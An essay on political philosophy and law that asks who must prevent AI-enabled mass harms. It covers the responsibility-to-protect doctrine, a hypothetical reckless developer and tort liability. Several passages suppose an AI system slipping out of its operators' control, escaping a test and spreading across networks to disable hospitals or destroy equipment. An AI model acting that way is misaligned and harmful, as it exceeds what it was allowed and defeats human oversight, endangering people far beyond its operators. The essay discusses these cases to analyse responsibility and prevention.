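# Who is responsible for preventing AI-enabled mass harms, and does a right to intervene imply a duty?

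## What is the question, and what is the responsibility to protect?

Responsibility for preventing AI-enabled mass harm is a topic in political philosophy and international law. An AI-enabled mass harm is death, injury or destruction on a very large scale in which an AI system is a main cause or tool. Someone may misuse the system, it may fail by accident, or its operators may lose control of it. Several parties could help prevent such harm. The developer (the company or other body that trains and releases the most capable systems) could refuse to build or release a dangerous one. The host state, which has jurisdiction over the developer or its computing facilities, could forbid the work. Outside states, meaning all other states, could put pressure on the developer or its host, alone or through bodies such as the United Nations.

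Two questions about these parties are easy to confuse. The first is who must prevent the harm, and how much of the work falls to each party. The second is whether outsiders must intervene when they are permitted to. To intervene is to take any measure, from sanctions to armed force, that aims to make a state or a developer stop a dangerous activity without its consent. Answering one question does not settle the other. Someone may be sure that a host state must control its developers but have no view about what other countries should do when it fails, or be sure that outsiders must step in without knowing which of the nearly two hundred states has to act.

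### May and must

A woman cycling beside a canal sees a boy struggling in the water. A lifebelt is a few steps away, behind a locked gate on private land.

She normally has a duty not to break the gate. Philosophers call such a duty *pro tanto*, meaning that it holds unless stronger reasons outweigh it. The need to save a drowning boy easily outweighs it, so she is permitted to break the gate. Being permitted to do something means only having no duty not to do it, which leaves open whether she has to break the gate.

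Must she break the gate, then? Almost everyone would say yes. But the permission is not what makes it so. What makes it so is that the boy will die otherwise, that the rescue costs her ten minutes and a scratched hand, and perhaps that nobody else is about. (Her duty to rescue him is pro tanto as well. If two more children were drowning further along and she could reach only them or him, it might give way.)

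Suppose instead that there is no lifebelt and the boy is just above a weir, where anyone who swims out to him will quite probably drown. The cyclist is still permitted to go in, and people would rightly admire her if she did, but she does not wrong the boy by staying on the bank. Swimming out is *supererogatory*, which means good to do but not required. The boy's need and her permission to help are the same in both versions, but she has a duty only when there is a lifebelt.

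We can write the same point in deontic logic, the logic of obligation, where O(x) means "x is required" and P(x) means "x is permitted". P(x) is defined as ¬O(¬x), meaning that refraining from x is not required. On the standard assumption that nobody is ever required both to do a thing and to refrain from it, O(x) entails P(x), so whatever is required is also permitted. But P(x) does not entail O(x), since in the weir case P(x) is true and O(x) is false. An argument from "may" to "must" therefore needs an added premise about the kind of case at hand.

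"Responsible" is ambiguous too. Suppose the boy is in the canal because his brother pushed him. The brother is responsible in the sense that he is to blame for what has already happened and may owe something to make up for it. But he may be unable to swim, and it is now up to the cyclist to see that the boy does not drown, though she has done nothing wrong. She is responsible for preventing a harm that has not yet happened. Often both kinds of responsibility fall on one person, because whoever creates a danger usually has the strongest duty to end it. When the culprit cannot or will not act, prevention falls to someone else, and people start to talk about intervention. For mass harm, prevention matters more than blame because after a large enough disaster there may be nobody left to compensate.

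Much of the philosophical writing on intervention relies on comparing states to individuals like the cyclist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Armed Humanitarian Intervention* describes this "domestic analogy", which holds that because individuals may use force to defend strangers against a deadly attack, states may too. Sovereignty, a state's claim to run its own affairs without interference, corresponds to the locked gate. One weakness of the analogy is that the cyclist risks her own life, whereas a government that sends an army risks other people's.

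### From Rwanda to the World Summit

The responsibility to protect (R2P) is the fullest attempt to say who must act when a state fails its people. Under this doctrine, each state must protect its population from mass atrocities, and other states must help it to do so and must act if it manifestly fails. The doctrine came out of two episodes in the 1990s that supported opposite conclusions about intervention.

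In Rwanda in 1994, killers murdered nearly a million people in about three months, and no outside army came to stop them. In 1999, NATO did use force against Yugoslavia over Kosovo, but without authorization from the United Nations Security Council, which has the legal power to approve military action. Some critics concluded from the decade that powerful states do too little to stop atrocities, and others that they claim too much freedom to use force. Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, asked the General Assembly: if intervention was an unacceptable assault on sovereignty, how should the world respond to a Rwanda, or to a Srebrenica, the Bosnian town where Serb forces in 1995 massacred thousands of civilians who had sought shelter in a UN "safe area"?

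Canada responded in September 2000 by setting up the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty (ICISS), a twelve-member body co-chaired by Gareth Evans of Australia and Mohamed Sahnoun of Algeria. The commission published its findings in December 2001. *The Responsibility to Protect* states that the Security Council refused to act in Rwanda even though some permanent members knew that people connected to the government were planning genocide, UN troops were already in the country, though too few, and workable strategies existed to prevent or at least reduce the slaughter.

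The commissioners argued that sovereignty is itself a responsibility. A state has the primary duty to protect the people on its territory. If it is unwilling or unable to do so, or is itself doing the killing, a fallback responsibility passes to the wider community of states. The commissioners divided this responsibility into preventing, reacting and rebuilding, and ranked prevention first. They defined intervention broadly, as action against a state or its leaders without consent, for purposes that the interveners claim are humanitarian or protective. This includes sanctions and criminal prosecutions as well as invasion, whereas the Internet Encyclopedia's definition of humanitarian intervention covers only military force. A duty to impose sanctions is much easier to accept than a duty to invade, so an argument for sanctions isn't enough to establish a duty to invade.

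The commission would allow military force only in response to large-scale loss of life or large-scale ethnic cleansing that was under way or imminently likely. The deaths did not have to be genocidal or even intended, so deaths from a state's neglect or inability to act could qualify. Interveners also had to aim mainly to halt or avert suffering, exhaust peaceful options first, use the minimum force necessary, and have a reasonable chance of succeeding without making matters worse. They were to ask the Security Council for authorization before acting.

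Nearly all of this is familiar from the just-war tradition, the long-standing body of thought about when war is morally defensible, but the commission drew a new conclusion from it, as Luke Glanville observes in *Is Just Intervention Morally Obligatory?* He notes that through the nineteenth and twentieth centuries people debated whether humanitarian intervention was permissible at all, and hardly anyone asked whether it was compulsory. Scholars in the 1990s held that an intervention which passed the just-war tests could be a matter of right, whereas the commission applied much the same tests and held that passing them produced a responsibility. Glanville writes that it gave "little justification" for this step beyond an appeal to common humanity and to ordinary people's need for protection.

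The commission's own text almost fully supports him. The commission gives three reasons for dropping the phrase "right to intervene": it draws attention to the interveners rather than the victims, it leaves out prevention and rebuilding, and it makes anyone who objects look anti-humanitarian before the debate has begun. These are sensible reasons to change the vocabulary, but they don't show that a state with a right to intervene also has a duty to. The commissioners conceded that new language does not change the substantive issues. When they stated the principle they saw emerging from state practice, they called intervention in such cases "supportable", which means that it is permitted.

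The commission did point to firmer foundations: the obligations inherent in sovereignty, the Security Council's responsibility for peace under the UN Charter, human rights treaties, and the recent practice of states. But these mostly establish what a state owes its own people and that the Council has a responsibility to keep the peace. They do not obviously oblige any one country to send soldiers into another. Glanville thinks the commission's conclusion was correct and offers his own argument for it, but he faults the commission for not providing one.

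Governments worded the idea more carefully when their heads of state met in New York in September 2005 and included R2P in two paragraphs of the UN General Assembly's *2005 World Summit Outcome*. In paragraph 138 they accepted that each state "has the responsibility to protect" the people living in it from genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and ethnic cleansing. (The R2P literature calls these the "four crimes", although ethnic cleansing is not a separate crime in international law and usually amounts to one of the others.) In paragraph 139 they added that the international community "also has the responsibility" to use diplomatic, humanitarian and other peaceful means to help protect people from those crimes.

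Where peaceful means are inadequate and national authorities "manifestly fail", the governments declared that "we are prepared to take collective action" through the Security Council, "on a case-by-case basis". This action could include measures under Chapter VII of the Charter, which allows the Council to impose sanctions and authorise force. On a plain reading, states accepted a responsibility to use peaceful means, but they said only that they were prepared to use coercion in some cases, without promising to do so.

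The United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect* acknowledges that the adopted version also omitted other parts of the commission's 2001 proposal. A comparison of the texts shows that among the omissions are the commission's conditions for the use of force, its request that the five permanent members of the Council not use their vetoes to block rescues where their own vital interests are not at stake, and the alternative routes it suggested if the Council was deadlocked. The threshold is also narrower, covering only the four crimes instead of any large-scale loss of life, intended or not.

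In 2009 Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon arranged the two paragraphs into the form in which most people now meet them. The United Nations' *Implementing the responsibility to protect*, his report to the General Assembly, describes three pillars:

- Pillar one is the responsibility of each state to protect everyone in its population, citizens or not, from the four crimes and from incitement to them.
- Pillar two is the commitment of the international community to help states do this.
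- Pillar three is the responsibility of member states to act together, promptly and firmly, where one of them is plainly failing to protect its people.

Under pillar three, Ban called a response that may include coercion a "responsibility", whereas the governments of 2005 had spoken of being prepared to respond. He did not claim that this loosened the law. Force remained subject to the Charter. R2P also applied only to the four crimes until member states decided otherwise, so it is doubtful whether the doctrine could cover a disaster caused by an AI system.

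Observers treated Darfur, in western Sudan, as the first test case for the responsibility to protect. Fighting broke out there in 2003, and government forces and allied militias killed civilians on a huge scale. As Amnéus recounts in *A Right to Humanitarian Intervention?* (2008), members of the Security Council could not agree in the summer of 2004 on whether the Council had any responsibility to protect Darfuris by force, and they argued over whether the job belonged to the United Nations or to the African Union. By 2008 the Council had passed more than twenty resolutions, and between 200,000 and 400,000 people had died. Amnéus lists many causes of the failure, including Sudanese obstruction, Chinese oil interests, American cooperation with Sudan against terrorism, and suspicion of humanitarian language after the invasion of Iraq. Darfur illustrates how easily a responsibility goes unmet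 when it belongs to "the international community" and to no state in particular. The failure doesn't show that no duty existed, since people and governments break duties all the time.

The doctrine has survived its failures, at least formally. The United Nations list of R2P documents includes a 2025 Secretary-General's report marking the doctrine's twentieth year.

### How real is the danger?

The commission met after the atrocities in Rwanda and Srebrenica, whereas the case for worrying about AI rests mostly on what systems can do, and so far it is strongest for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) designated GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the policy by which it classifies dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI, Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security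 flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. By late October a cheaper model had reached the same threshold. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Terra, with the protections it had built for Astra, to all its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users, and to outside software developers at one dollar per million input tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads). The threshold describes what a model can do, and the protections should keep ordinary customers from using all of that capability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, lists monitoring and blocking safeguards among these protections. However, OpenAI both classifies its models and runs the safeguards.

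For biological weapons the evidence is more mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment, a randomised trial. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together model the making of a virus. Half had only the internet, and the others also had the leading language models, with the safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%), so the main outcome showed no sign of an advantage. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated about a 1.4-fold improvement in success on a typical task, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect and a modest hindrance.

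It is debatable how reassuring this result is. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' transcripts and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice, including consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. A repeat with current systems might find a larger effect, though nobody has shown this yet. The trial also tested only novices, so its null result does not apply to people with training. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, quoted from a Guardian report in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, thinks that AI amplifies existing expertise, and experts in the same report see the more immediate risk in organisations that already have laboratories and trained staff. However, Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic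 AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological-weapons project on its own initiative, and calls the risk serious but prospective. That seems a fair description of AI-enabled mass harm in general, since there is enough evidence to take the possibility seriously but far too little to estimate its probability.

### Developer D and the states around it

One hypothetical case lets us examine the moral question while the facts remain uncertain. Developer D, in host state S, is training a new AI system. Outside evaluators with a good record have examined it and think it may cause mass deaths, in S and abroad. Nobody has died. D disagrees with the evaluators and continues training. The government of S has read the evaluation and will not act.

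Unlike Rwanda's government in 1994, the government of S is not murdering anyone and does not want anyone to die. It may believe D's engineers, want the revenue, or fear that a rival will build the same system first. Its citizens are in danger along with everyone else.

Three outside states could respond. State A supplies the specialised chips on which D trains its system. State B is a neighbour of S. State C is distant and poor and has little that S or D needs, although the harm could reach its people too. Their options range from a formal protest, through a halt to chip deliveries and economic sanctions, to sabotage or an air strike on D's data centre. These measures differ greatly in what they would cost, whom they would hurt and how likely they are to work, and the same measure might be permissible for A but pointless for C.

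Suppose that at least one of these interventions is permissible. The step that the commission took in 2001 would then turn the permission into a duty. Nobody who takes that step needs to hold that permissible acts are always required, since the weir disposes of that idea. The claim is that *here*, with so many lives at stake, whoever may intervene must. Put as an argument, it has two premises and a conclusion, and the conclusion mentions "outsiders" without naming A, B or C:

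1. Outside intervention to stop D is permissible.
2. What is permissible here is required.
3. So outsiders must intervene.

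## Do AI-enabled mass harms fall under the responsibility to protect?

If the responsibility to protect covered Developer D, states A, B and C would have much less to prove. In 2005, every member of the United Nations accepted a responsibility to use peaceful means against the four crimes, so outsiders could hold S and each other to that commitment without first having to argue that somebody must act.

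International criminal law narrowly defines three of the four crimes, all except ethnic cleansing. Genocide is killing, or one of a few other acts, with the intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. War crimes are serious breaches of the laws of war, so they require an armed conflict. Crimes against humanity are the widest category. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, these are acts such as murder committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians that furthers the policy of a state or an organisation. The Statute also normally requires that the perpetrator mean to cause the deaths or know that they will follow in the ordinary course of events. An engineer who knowingly takes a one-in-ten chance of killing a million people would not meet this requirement.

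### Five scenarios

Suppose a government uses AI to pick out members of an ethnic minority from surveillance footage and sends drones to kill them. This is an ordinary case for R2P, because the definitions of the crimes it covers concern what people do and intend, not which tools they use. AI may make guilt harder to prove, though. In the United Nations' *Responsibility to protect* (2025), the Secretary-General warned that it can be difficult to determine who is responsible for deploying AI-enabled technology on the battlefield, and that this may encourage its use and lead to more atrocities.

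Suppose a private group uses an AI model to design a virus and releases it in several cities. Private organisations can commit crimes against humanity, and the UN Secretary-General's latest R2P report, *Sustained implementation of the responsibility to protect* (2026), includes non-state actors among those who may set an atrocity in motion. A lone attacker is a harder case, since one person is not an organisation. There is also no attack until the virus is released, but R2P includes a responsibility to prevent the four crimes and, according to the same report, is relevant well before they are imminent. A government that learns of the plot therefore already has a responsibility to stop it.

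The case is different if D loses control of its system, which spreads to computers abroad and disables hospitals and water plants in a dozen countries. Thousands die, but no person attacked them. The International Criminal Court can try only people, and D's managers neither wanted the deaths nor knew they would follow. They may be guilty of manslaughter under the law of S, but not of a crime against humanity. An accident resembles the four crimes even less. If a faulty AI controller shuts down a country's power grid in January and thousands freeze to death, there is no perpetrator, no intention to kill and no attack.

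That leaves S, whose government knowingly lets D continue. A government can commit crimes against humanity through inaction, but only in exceptional circumstances. Under the Elements of Crimes, which the court's member states adopted to help interpret the Statute, the inaction must be consciously aimed at encouraging an attack, and inaction alone does not prove such a policy. The government of S does not want an attack, and so far D has harmed no one.

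Deaths from neglect could meet the 2001 commission's wider threshold, which also expressly included overwhelming natural or environmental catastrophes where the state could not or would not cope or call for help. Governments left these catastrophes out in 2005.

| Scenario | One of the four crimes (2005)? | What is missing | Within the 2001 commission's threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government uses AI to kill civilians | Yes | Nothing | Yes |
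| A private group makes a weapon with AI | Probably, if an organisation uses it on civilians | Before use, the attack; for a lone attacker, an organisation | Yes, if mass deaths are imminent and the state cannot or will not stop them |
| A developer loses control of a system | No | A human perpetrator, intent | Probably, if the state cannot or will not cope |
| An accident in critical infrastructure | No | A perpetrator, intent, an attack | Probably, on the same condition |
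| A host state tolerates a reckless developer | No | Intent, an attack, harm under way | Only once mass deaths are imminent |

### Cyclone Nargis

Cyclone Nargis tested the narrower wording within three years, when it struck Myanmar on 2 and 3 May 2008 and flooded much of the Irrawaddy delta. *The responsibility to protect the survivors of natural disaster* (Barber, 2009) reports 130,000 people dead or missing and 2.4 million affected. *Cyclone Nargis and the Responsibility to Protect* (Asia Pacific Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, 2008) says that the military government was obviously unable to respond effectively, yet allowed only limited access to foreign aid.

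On 7 May the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, proposed that the Security Council use R2P to authorise aid deliveries and impose them on Myanmar's government. A statement archived by the Global Policy Forum records objections that he had departed from what governments agreed in 2005 and equated R2P with military force. *"Responsibility to Protect" Does Not Apply to Myanmar* (Lee, 2008) reported that Edward Luck, the UN's special adviser on R2P, held that the doctrine did not apply, though he thought older human-rights concepts did. Russia, China and South Africa opposed the French proposal. China's ambassador called the situation a natural disaster and no business of the Council's, according to another account archived by the Global Policy Forum.

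On 23 May, three weeks after the storm, Ban Ki-moon obtained the generals' promise to admit more aid, although America (2008) reported that relief agencies doubted they would keep it. Kouchner later withdrew his proposal because he considered it inappropriate where there was no conflict, according to E-International Relations' *Burma and the responsibility to protect*.

The difficult question about Cyclone Nargis was whether the generals committed a crime by keeping help out. At a discussion summarised by the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, some participants thought the generals' state of mind mattered far less than the effect of their conduct. One of them considered the regime criminal even before the storm, because its neglect of public health had perhaps killed 100,000 people, but did not think its neglect after the storm called for R2P. Another thought the danger of mass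 death from neglect was reason enough for the Council to take up the matter. Brookings' *The Burma Cyclone and the Responsibility to Protect* makes a firmer case for applying R2P to Nargis: a natural disaster had quickly become a human-made one, quite possibly involving crimes against humanity, and the Council could have met and applied political pressure under R2P without sending troops.

An AI accident would raise the same question. The failure of the power grid falls outside the 2005 text, but if the government then turned away foreign engineers and doctors while its people froze, its conduct might fall within the text, provided the obstruction was deliberate enough to amount to an attack on them. The comparison with Nargis is much less useful for D, where nobody is dead and there is no relief to obstruct.

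It is unclear whether appealing to R2P helped the survivors. Security Council Report's *Update Report No. 4* judged that the French attempt seemed to have strengthened opposition to Council action. But the Brookings piece notes that some of R2P's supporters thought Kouchner had usefully played the "bad cop" by pushing the generals towards the UN and their South-East Asian neighbours. The order of events fits both accounts.

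### Two proposals for a wider doctrine

One way to bring S under R2P is to change what counts as an atrocity. Rosalia Carlson (2025), in *The responsibility to protect: An expansion of scope*, an undergraduate research poster at the University of Victoria, argues that R2P should apply to states that are "neither malicious nor weak, but negligent". Her example is the killing of women and girls in Mexico. She cites 5,759 reported femicides between January 2016 and March 2022, and evidence that police often fail to question suspects. She compares this with 500 to 700 civilian deaths in Libya in 2011 and about 700 in Myanmar in 2021, both of which she treats as clear breaches of R2P. She defines a mass atrocity by a state's large-scale failure to prevent an obviously avoidable, systematic harm. In her view, it should not matter that the killing in Mexico has gone on for years, that Mexico is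 a stable democracy, or that its government is not doing the killing.

Carlson does not discuss AI, but her definition would describe S rather well if D's system began to kill people. But the definition has little support. In Libya and Myanmar the governments both killed civilians and failed to protect them, so we cannot learn from these examples whether failing to protect people is enough to count as an atrocity. The definition also seems far too broad. Governments fail to prevent avoidable, systematic deaths from air pollution and road accidents, and few people want the Security Council to deal with road safety. Even where her definition applies, Carlson considers military intervention inappropriate in stable or democratic countries, doubts that sanctions protect anyone, and would look into alternatives such as judicial assistance. On her version of R2P, outsiders could hold S to account,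 but they could hardly justify bombing D's data centre.

Negligence also doesn't solve the problem of timing, because Mexican women had been dying for years and D has killed nobody. *A Duty to Prevent* (Feinstein and Slaughter, 2004) addresses threats that have not yet materialised. Written in the year after the invasion of Iraq, it proposes, as a "corollary" to R2P, that states have a collective duty to prevent rulers without internal checks on their power from acquiring or using weapons of mass destruction. It argues that it makes no difference to the victims whether a ruler executes them over time or kills them all in an instant. It also argues that waiting is dangerous, because outsiders may discover a closed country's weapons too late, and undoing a nuclear programme is far harder than preventing one. It concludes that states should act early and together, mostly by means short of force,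 such as security guarantees, embargoes and inspections. Recognising the duty would also shift the burden of proof onto the suspected government.

Someone could make nearly the same argument about D. A finished model is easy to copy, so stopping D during training is probably easier than recovering the model once it has spread. But Feinstein and Slaughter limit their duty to rulers without internal checks, because open societies expose their governments to scrutiny and opposition. They also exempt China, because they think the duty has to apply where it can do some good. Most leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so a duty on the same pattern would exempt the two host states that matter most.

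### Dilution, consent and abuse

Gareth Evans, who had co-chaired the 2001 commission, rejected the supposed corollary within months, chiefly because he worried that it would dilute R2P. In *Uneasy Bedfellows*, Evans (2004) explained that the commission had set a high threshold for military action in the hope of winning broad agreement. Widening the grounds for coercion would make agreement less likely, and he feared that R2P would be "strangled at birth" if people thought the duty to prevent was in harmony with it. Governments did adopt R2P in 2005, but in a narrower form than the commission's and without any duty to prevent the spread of weapons, which is some evidence that he had judged their mood correctly.

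Governments agreed in 2005 that R2P covers four crimes, and that agreement gives it political weight. Telling them now that they also accepted responsibility for unsafe software would hold them to a commitment they never made, and it might lead some of them to regret the 2005 agreement.

Evans also thought the "duty to prevent" was open to abuse, because it let states judge regimes by what they were instead of what they did and required too little proof. Iraq supports his view. Feinstein and Slaughter acknowledged that American forces seemed to be finding no stocks of weapons there, only the intention and capacity to build them, but they still held that the nature of Saddam Hussein's regime and its ambitions should have marked Iraq out from the beginning. Suspicions about AI would be even harder to check. D and its evaluators already disagree, and a state that wants its own companies to catch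 up has an obvious motive for siding with the evaluators. State A could halt its chip deliveries to hurt a competitor and call it protection. Many governments already distrust the way others apply R2P. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the 2026 UN General Assembly Plenary Meeting* (2026) reports that 20 speakers on behalf of 68 states referred to Gaza and the Occupied Palestinian Territory in a July 2026 debate that drew attention to double standards.

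This doesn't mean that outsiders may ignore S. Evans wanted tougher rules against proliferation, as long as they applied equally to Norway and North Korea. His objections count against putting AI disasters under R2P, but states may still have a duty to prevent such disasters on some other basis.

### What the United Nations has said about AI and R2P

UN officials and governments now mention AI when they discuss R2P, but almost always as a tool of war or incitement. The Secretary-General's 2026 report mentions AI once, in a sentence on technology in armed conflict. He went a little further in his 2025 report, where he also mentioned the danger to civilians from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and called for cooperation to regulate digital technologies consistently with R2P.

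At the General Assembly's debate on 6 July 2026, 11 speakers for 18 states raised the risks of new technologies, including AI and disinformation. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect calls this an increasing number, though speakers at the meeting represented 89 countries in all. South Korea asked the UN office responsible for R2P to adapt its early-warning methods to atrocities that technology makes possible. Switzerland warned against using drones, autonomous weapons or military AI as an excuse to read existing law loosely. In his remarks to the same meeting, *Amid Rise in Conflicts, Impunity for International Law Violations*, Secretary-General Guterres spoke of increasingly autonomous weapons and online hate speech but did not mention accidents or loss of control.

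The UN handles those dangers elsewhere. On the day of the debate, Africanews (2026) reported that Guterres had used a separate UN meeting in Geneva to call for a global system to govern AI. In September, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an existential risk. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports that he asked the countries that host AI development, and those in its supply chains, to agree on what the technology must never do. His request would cover both S and A, and it does not depend on any of the four crimes.

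### Where the analogy breaks

R2P applies directly to atrocities that a government or private organisation might commit with AI, but it can only serve as a model for accidents, loss of control and reckless developers. Parts of the model transfer well. S has authority over D because D works on its territory, and it is natural to think that this authority brings responsibility, as the commission held about sovereignty in general. It also makes sense for outsiders to begin with prevention and assistance, and to turn to pressure if S proves unwilling or unable to act. But AI harms differ from atrocities in ways that affect what outsiders may do and what they can achieve.

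R2P concerns what happens to a state's own population, whereas D's system may kill people in B and C. Those states would be defending themselves as well as rescuing others, so they may have a stronger legal case outside R2P than within it. Evans pointed out that the UN Charter offers almost no basis for intervening in purely internal atrocities, but already has rules about international threats. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) treats advances in civilian AI as a possible risk to international peace and security, which the Security Council usually deals with.

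Atrocities also have a long record to learn from. The Secretary-General's 2026 report describes a body of knowledge about their warning signs and triggers that draws on historians, survivors and court findings. There has been no AI catastrophe to study in this way, so D's evaluators have to reason from tests and models. An AI catastrophe also may not be a single event. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) separates sudden from gradual loss of control, and in a gradual case there might never be a day when everyone could agree that S had manifestly failed.

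People who commit atrocities typically target a group they regard as a threat or an obstacle. D's system would endanger everyone, including the ministers of S and D's own engineers, so better evidence might change their minds, whereas it would not have changed the minds of the killers in Rwanda. However, D's work may also bring real benefits. Stopping a massacre deprives nobody of anything worth having, but if outsiders stop D and the evaluators were wrong, people may needlessly lose useful medicines or their livelihoods.

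Finally, whatever success R2P has had came against states much weaker than those that host the leading developers. Under paragraph 139, coercive action goes through the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. Even if governments agreed to add AI disasters to the list of crimes, either country could veto coercive action against itself.

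## What do AI developers owe?

Developer D can end the danger tomorrow by stopping training, whatever the Security Council or the government of S does. It also has a stronger reason to act than anyone else because it created the risk.

Suppose a lock-keeper on the cyclist's canal is about to open a sluice while a boy is swimming just below it, and the rush of water would probably drown the boy. The lock-keeper has to wait, even if a barge company will fine him for the delay and even if he will lose his job. The cyclist could stay on the bank once a rescue became too dangerous, because she had done nothing to put the boy in the water, but the lock-keeper has no such excuse, since he would be keeping his job by endangering the boy. D is in the lock-keeper's position, because it can earn the revenue it would lose by pausing only by exposing other people to the risk.

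The duty not to endanger others rules out unreasonable risks, not all risks, since even driving to work puts others at some risk. Whether a risk is reasonable depends on how likely and how bad the harm is, what precautions are available, and whether the people exposed gain anything or had any say. The losses from stopping count too, but they have to be weighed against the size of the risk. There is no fixed limit on those losses beyond which the developer is excused, as there may be for a rescuer. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people amounts, on average, to a thousand deaths, and it is hard to think of a commercial loss that would justify that.

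D may reply that its system will also save lives, and that patients will die while D waits. This is a serious objection to pausing. But providing a cure sooner is a form of rescue, and we don't normally let people endanger strangers to rescue others.

D also sincerely disagrees with its evaluators, but sincerity is a poor safeguard here. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) compares the problem to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has often overvalued the lot. If every company relies on its own estimate of the danger, those that go ahead will tend to be those that have underestimated it. Suppose the true risk is 5%, five companies estimate it at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9%, and each would go ahead only if its own estimate were below 2%. Only the company that estimated 1% builds the system, and it has honestly put the risk at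 a fifth of its true size. So D owes the people it endangers a check on its judgement by someone who doesn't profit from the answer.

### When somebody else does the damage

Suppose a developer releases an AI system and a criminal uses it to write a computer worm that wrecks hospital records. The criminal is to blame, but the developer may also be responsible, depending on how much control it had over the misuse, whether it could have foreseen it, and what it gained from the release.

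A developer isn't responsible for a harm just because it was foreseeable. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a digital wallet and steal the contents. Anyone who teaches programming to millions can foresee that a few pupils will become thieves, but could prevent it only by giving up teaching. In a case from van der Merwe and colleagues, a company releases a powerful system without evaluating how people might misuse it or fitting reasonably effective safeguards, and a criminal uses it to build a worm that he couldn't have built otherwise. This company could have prevented the harm with little burden on honest users. The two cases seem to differ mainly in how much control the developer had over the harm.

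Benefiting from the system supports a weaker duty, which is to pay for harm even if there was no duty to prevent it. D's profits don't show that it was wrong to release the system, but they are a reason for D, rather than the hospitals, to bear the loss when things go wrong.

D can also give up control by publishing its system's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anyone can then run and alter a copy, and D can't recall it. D is still responsible for that decision, because it gave up control knowingly. D is responsible in much the same way if thieves take the weights from its badly guarded servers. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that nuclear operators stay liable for harm that outsiders cause when the operator's security was inadequate, and argues that AI companies should carry similar responsibility. Publishing weights isn't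 always wrong, though. Ramakrishnan notes that once many models can find security flaws, publishing another may help defenders more than attackers.

American courts now tend to excuse a defendant from liability for a third party's crime only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. AI companies have publicly warned about misuse, as van der Merwe and colleagues observe, so they will struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable. However, judges have sometimes protected gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability socially undesirable. Courts in different states may well disagree about whether AI companies are liable.

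### One harm under two rules

These cases belong to tort law, under which injured people can sue for compensation. The usual standard is *negligence*: a defendant is liable if its failure to take reasonable care caused the injury. Under *strict liability*, a defendant pays even if it took all reasonable care. American courts apply strict liability to a few "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as keeping tigers or blasting with dynamite. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* explains that a serious risk may remain in these activities however careful everyone is. According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers currently.

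Suppose D's system escapes from a test, spreads across the internet and destroys equipment worth $400 million. Under negligence, the equipment's owners have to show that D was careless. If D ran the test on a machine connected to its office network, they will probably recover the $400 million. D can't avoid liability by showing that its competitors do the same. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case in which a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court found a breach of the duty of care because a radio was cheap compared with the lost cargo. But if D had taken every known precaution and the system got out through a flaw that nobody had discovered, the owners would probably recover nothing. Under strict liability, D would pay the $400 million in both cases.

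The two rules also give D different incentives before any escape. Suppose the chance of an escape is 2% even with every known precaution, and D could halve it by waiting six months for better containment, at a cost of $3 million. Waiting would prevent $4 million of expected damage (1% of $400 million), so it is worthwhile overall. Under strict liability, D would wait because it would have to pay for all of the damage. Under negligence, D would wait only if it expected a court to call going ahead unreasonable.

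Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, doubts that courts would do so. If he runs someone over in his SUV, the court asks whether he was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk to others. He expects courts to ask, similarly, whether D ran the standard tests, not whether anyone should have trained such a system at all. Nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably safe, so the best current practice may not be good enough. Weil concludes that courts should treat the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems) as abnormally dangerous.

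Ramakrishnan replies that judges can already find an activity too dangerous to carry on. In a 1951 English case, Lord Reid said that if cricket can't be played on a ground without substantial risk, it should not be played there. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty by marketing a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. Ramakrishnan seems right that courts have this power. But a company deciding whether to wait six months needs to predict how courts will use it, and there is very little case law on general-purpose AI to base a prediction on.

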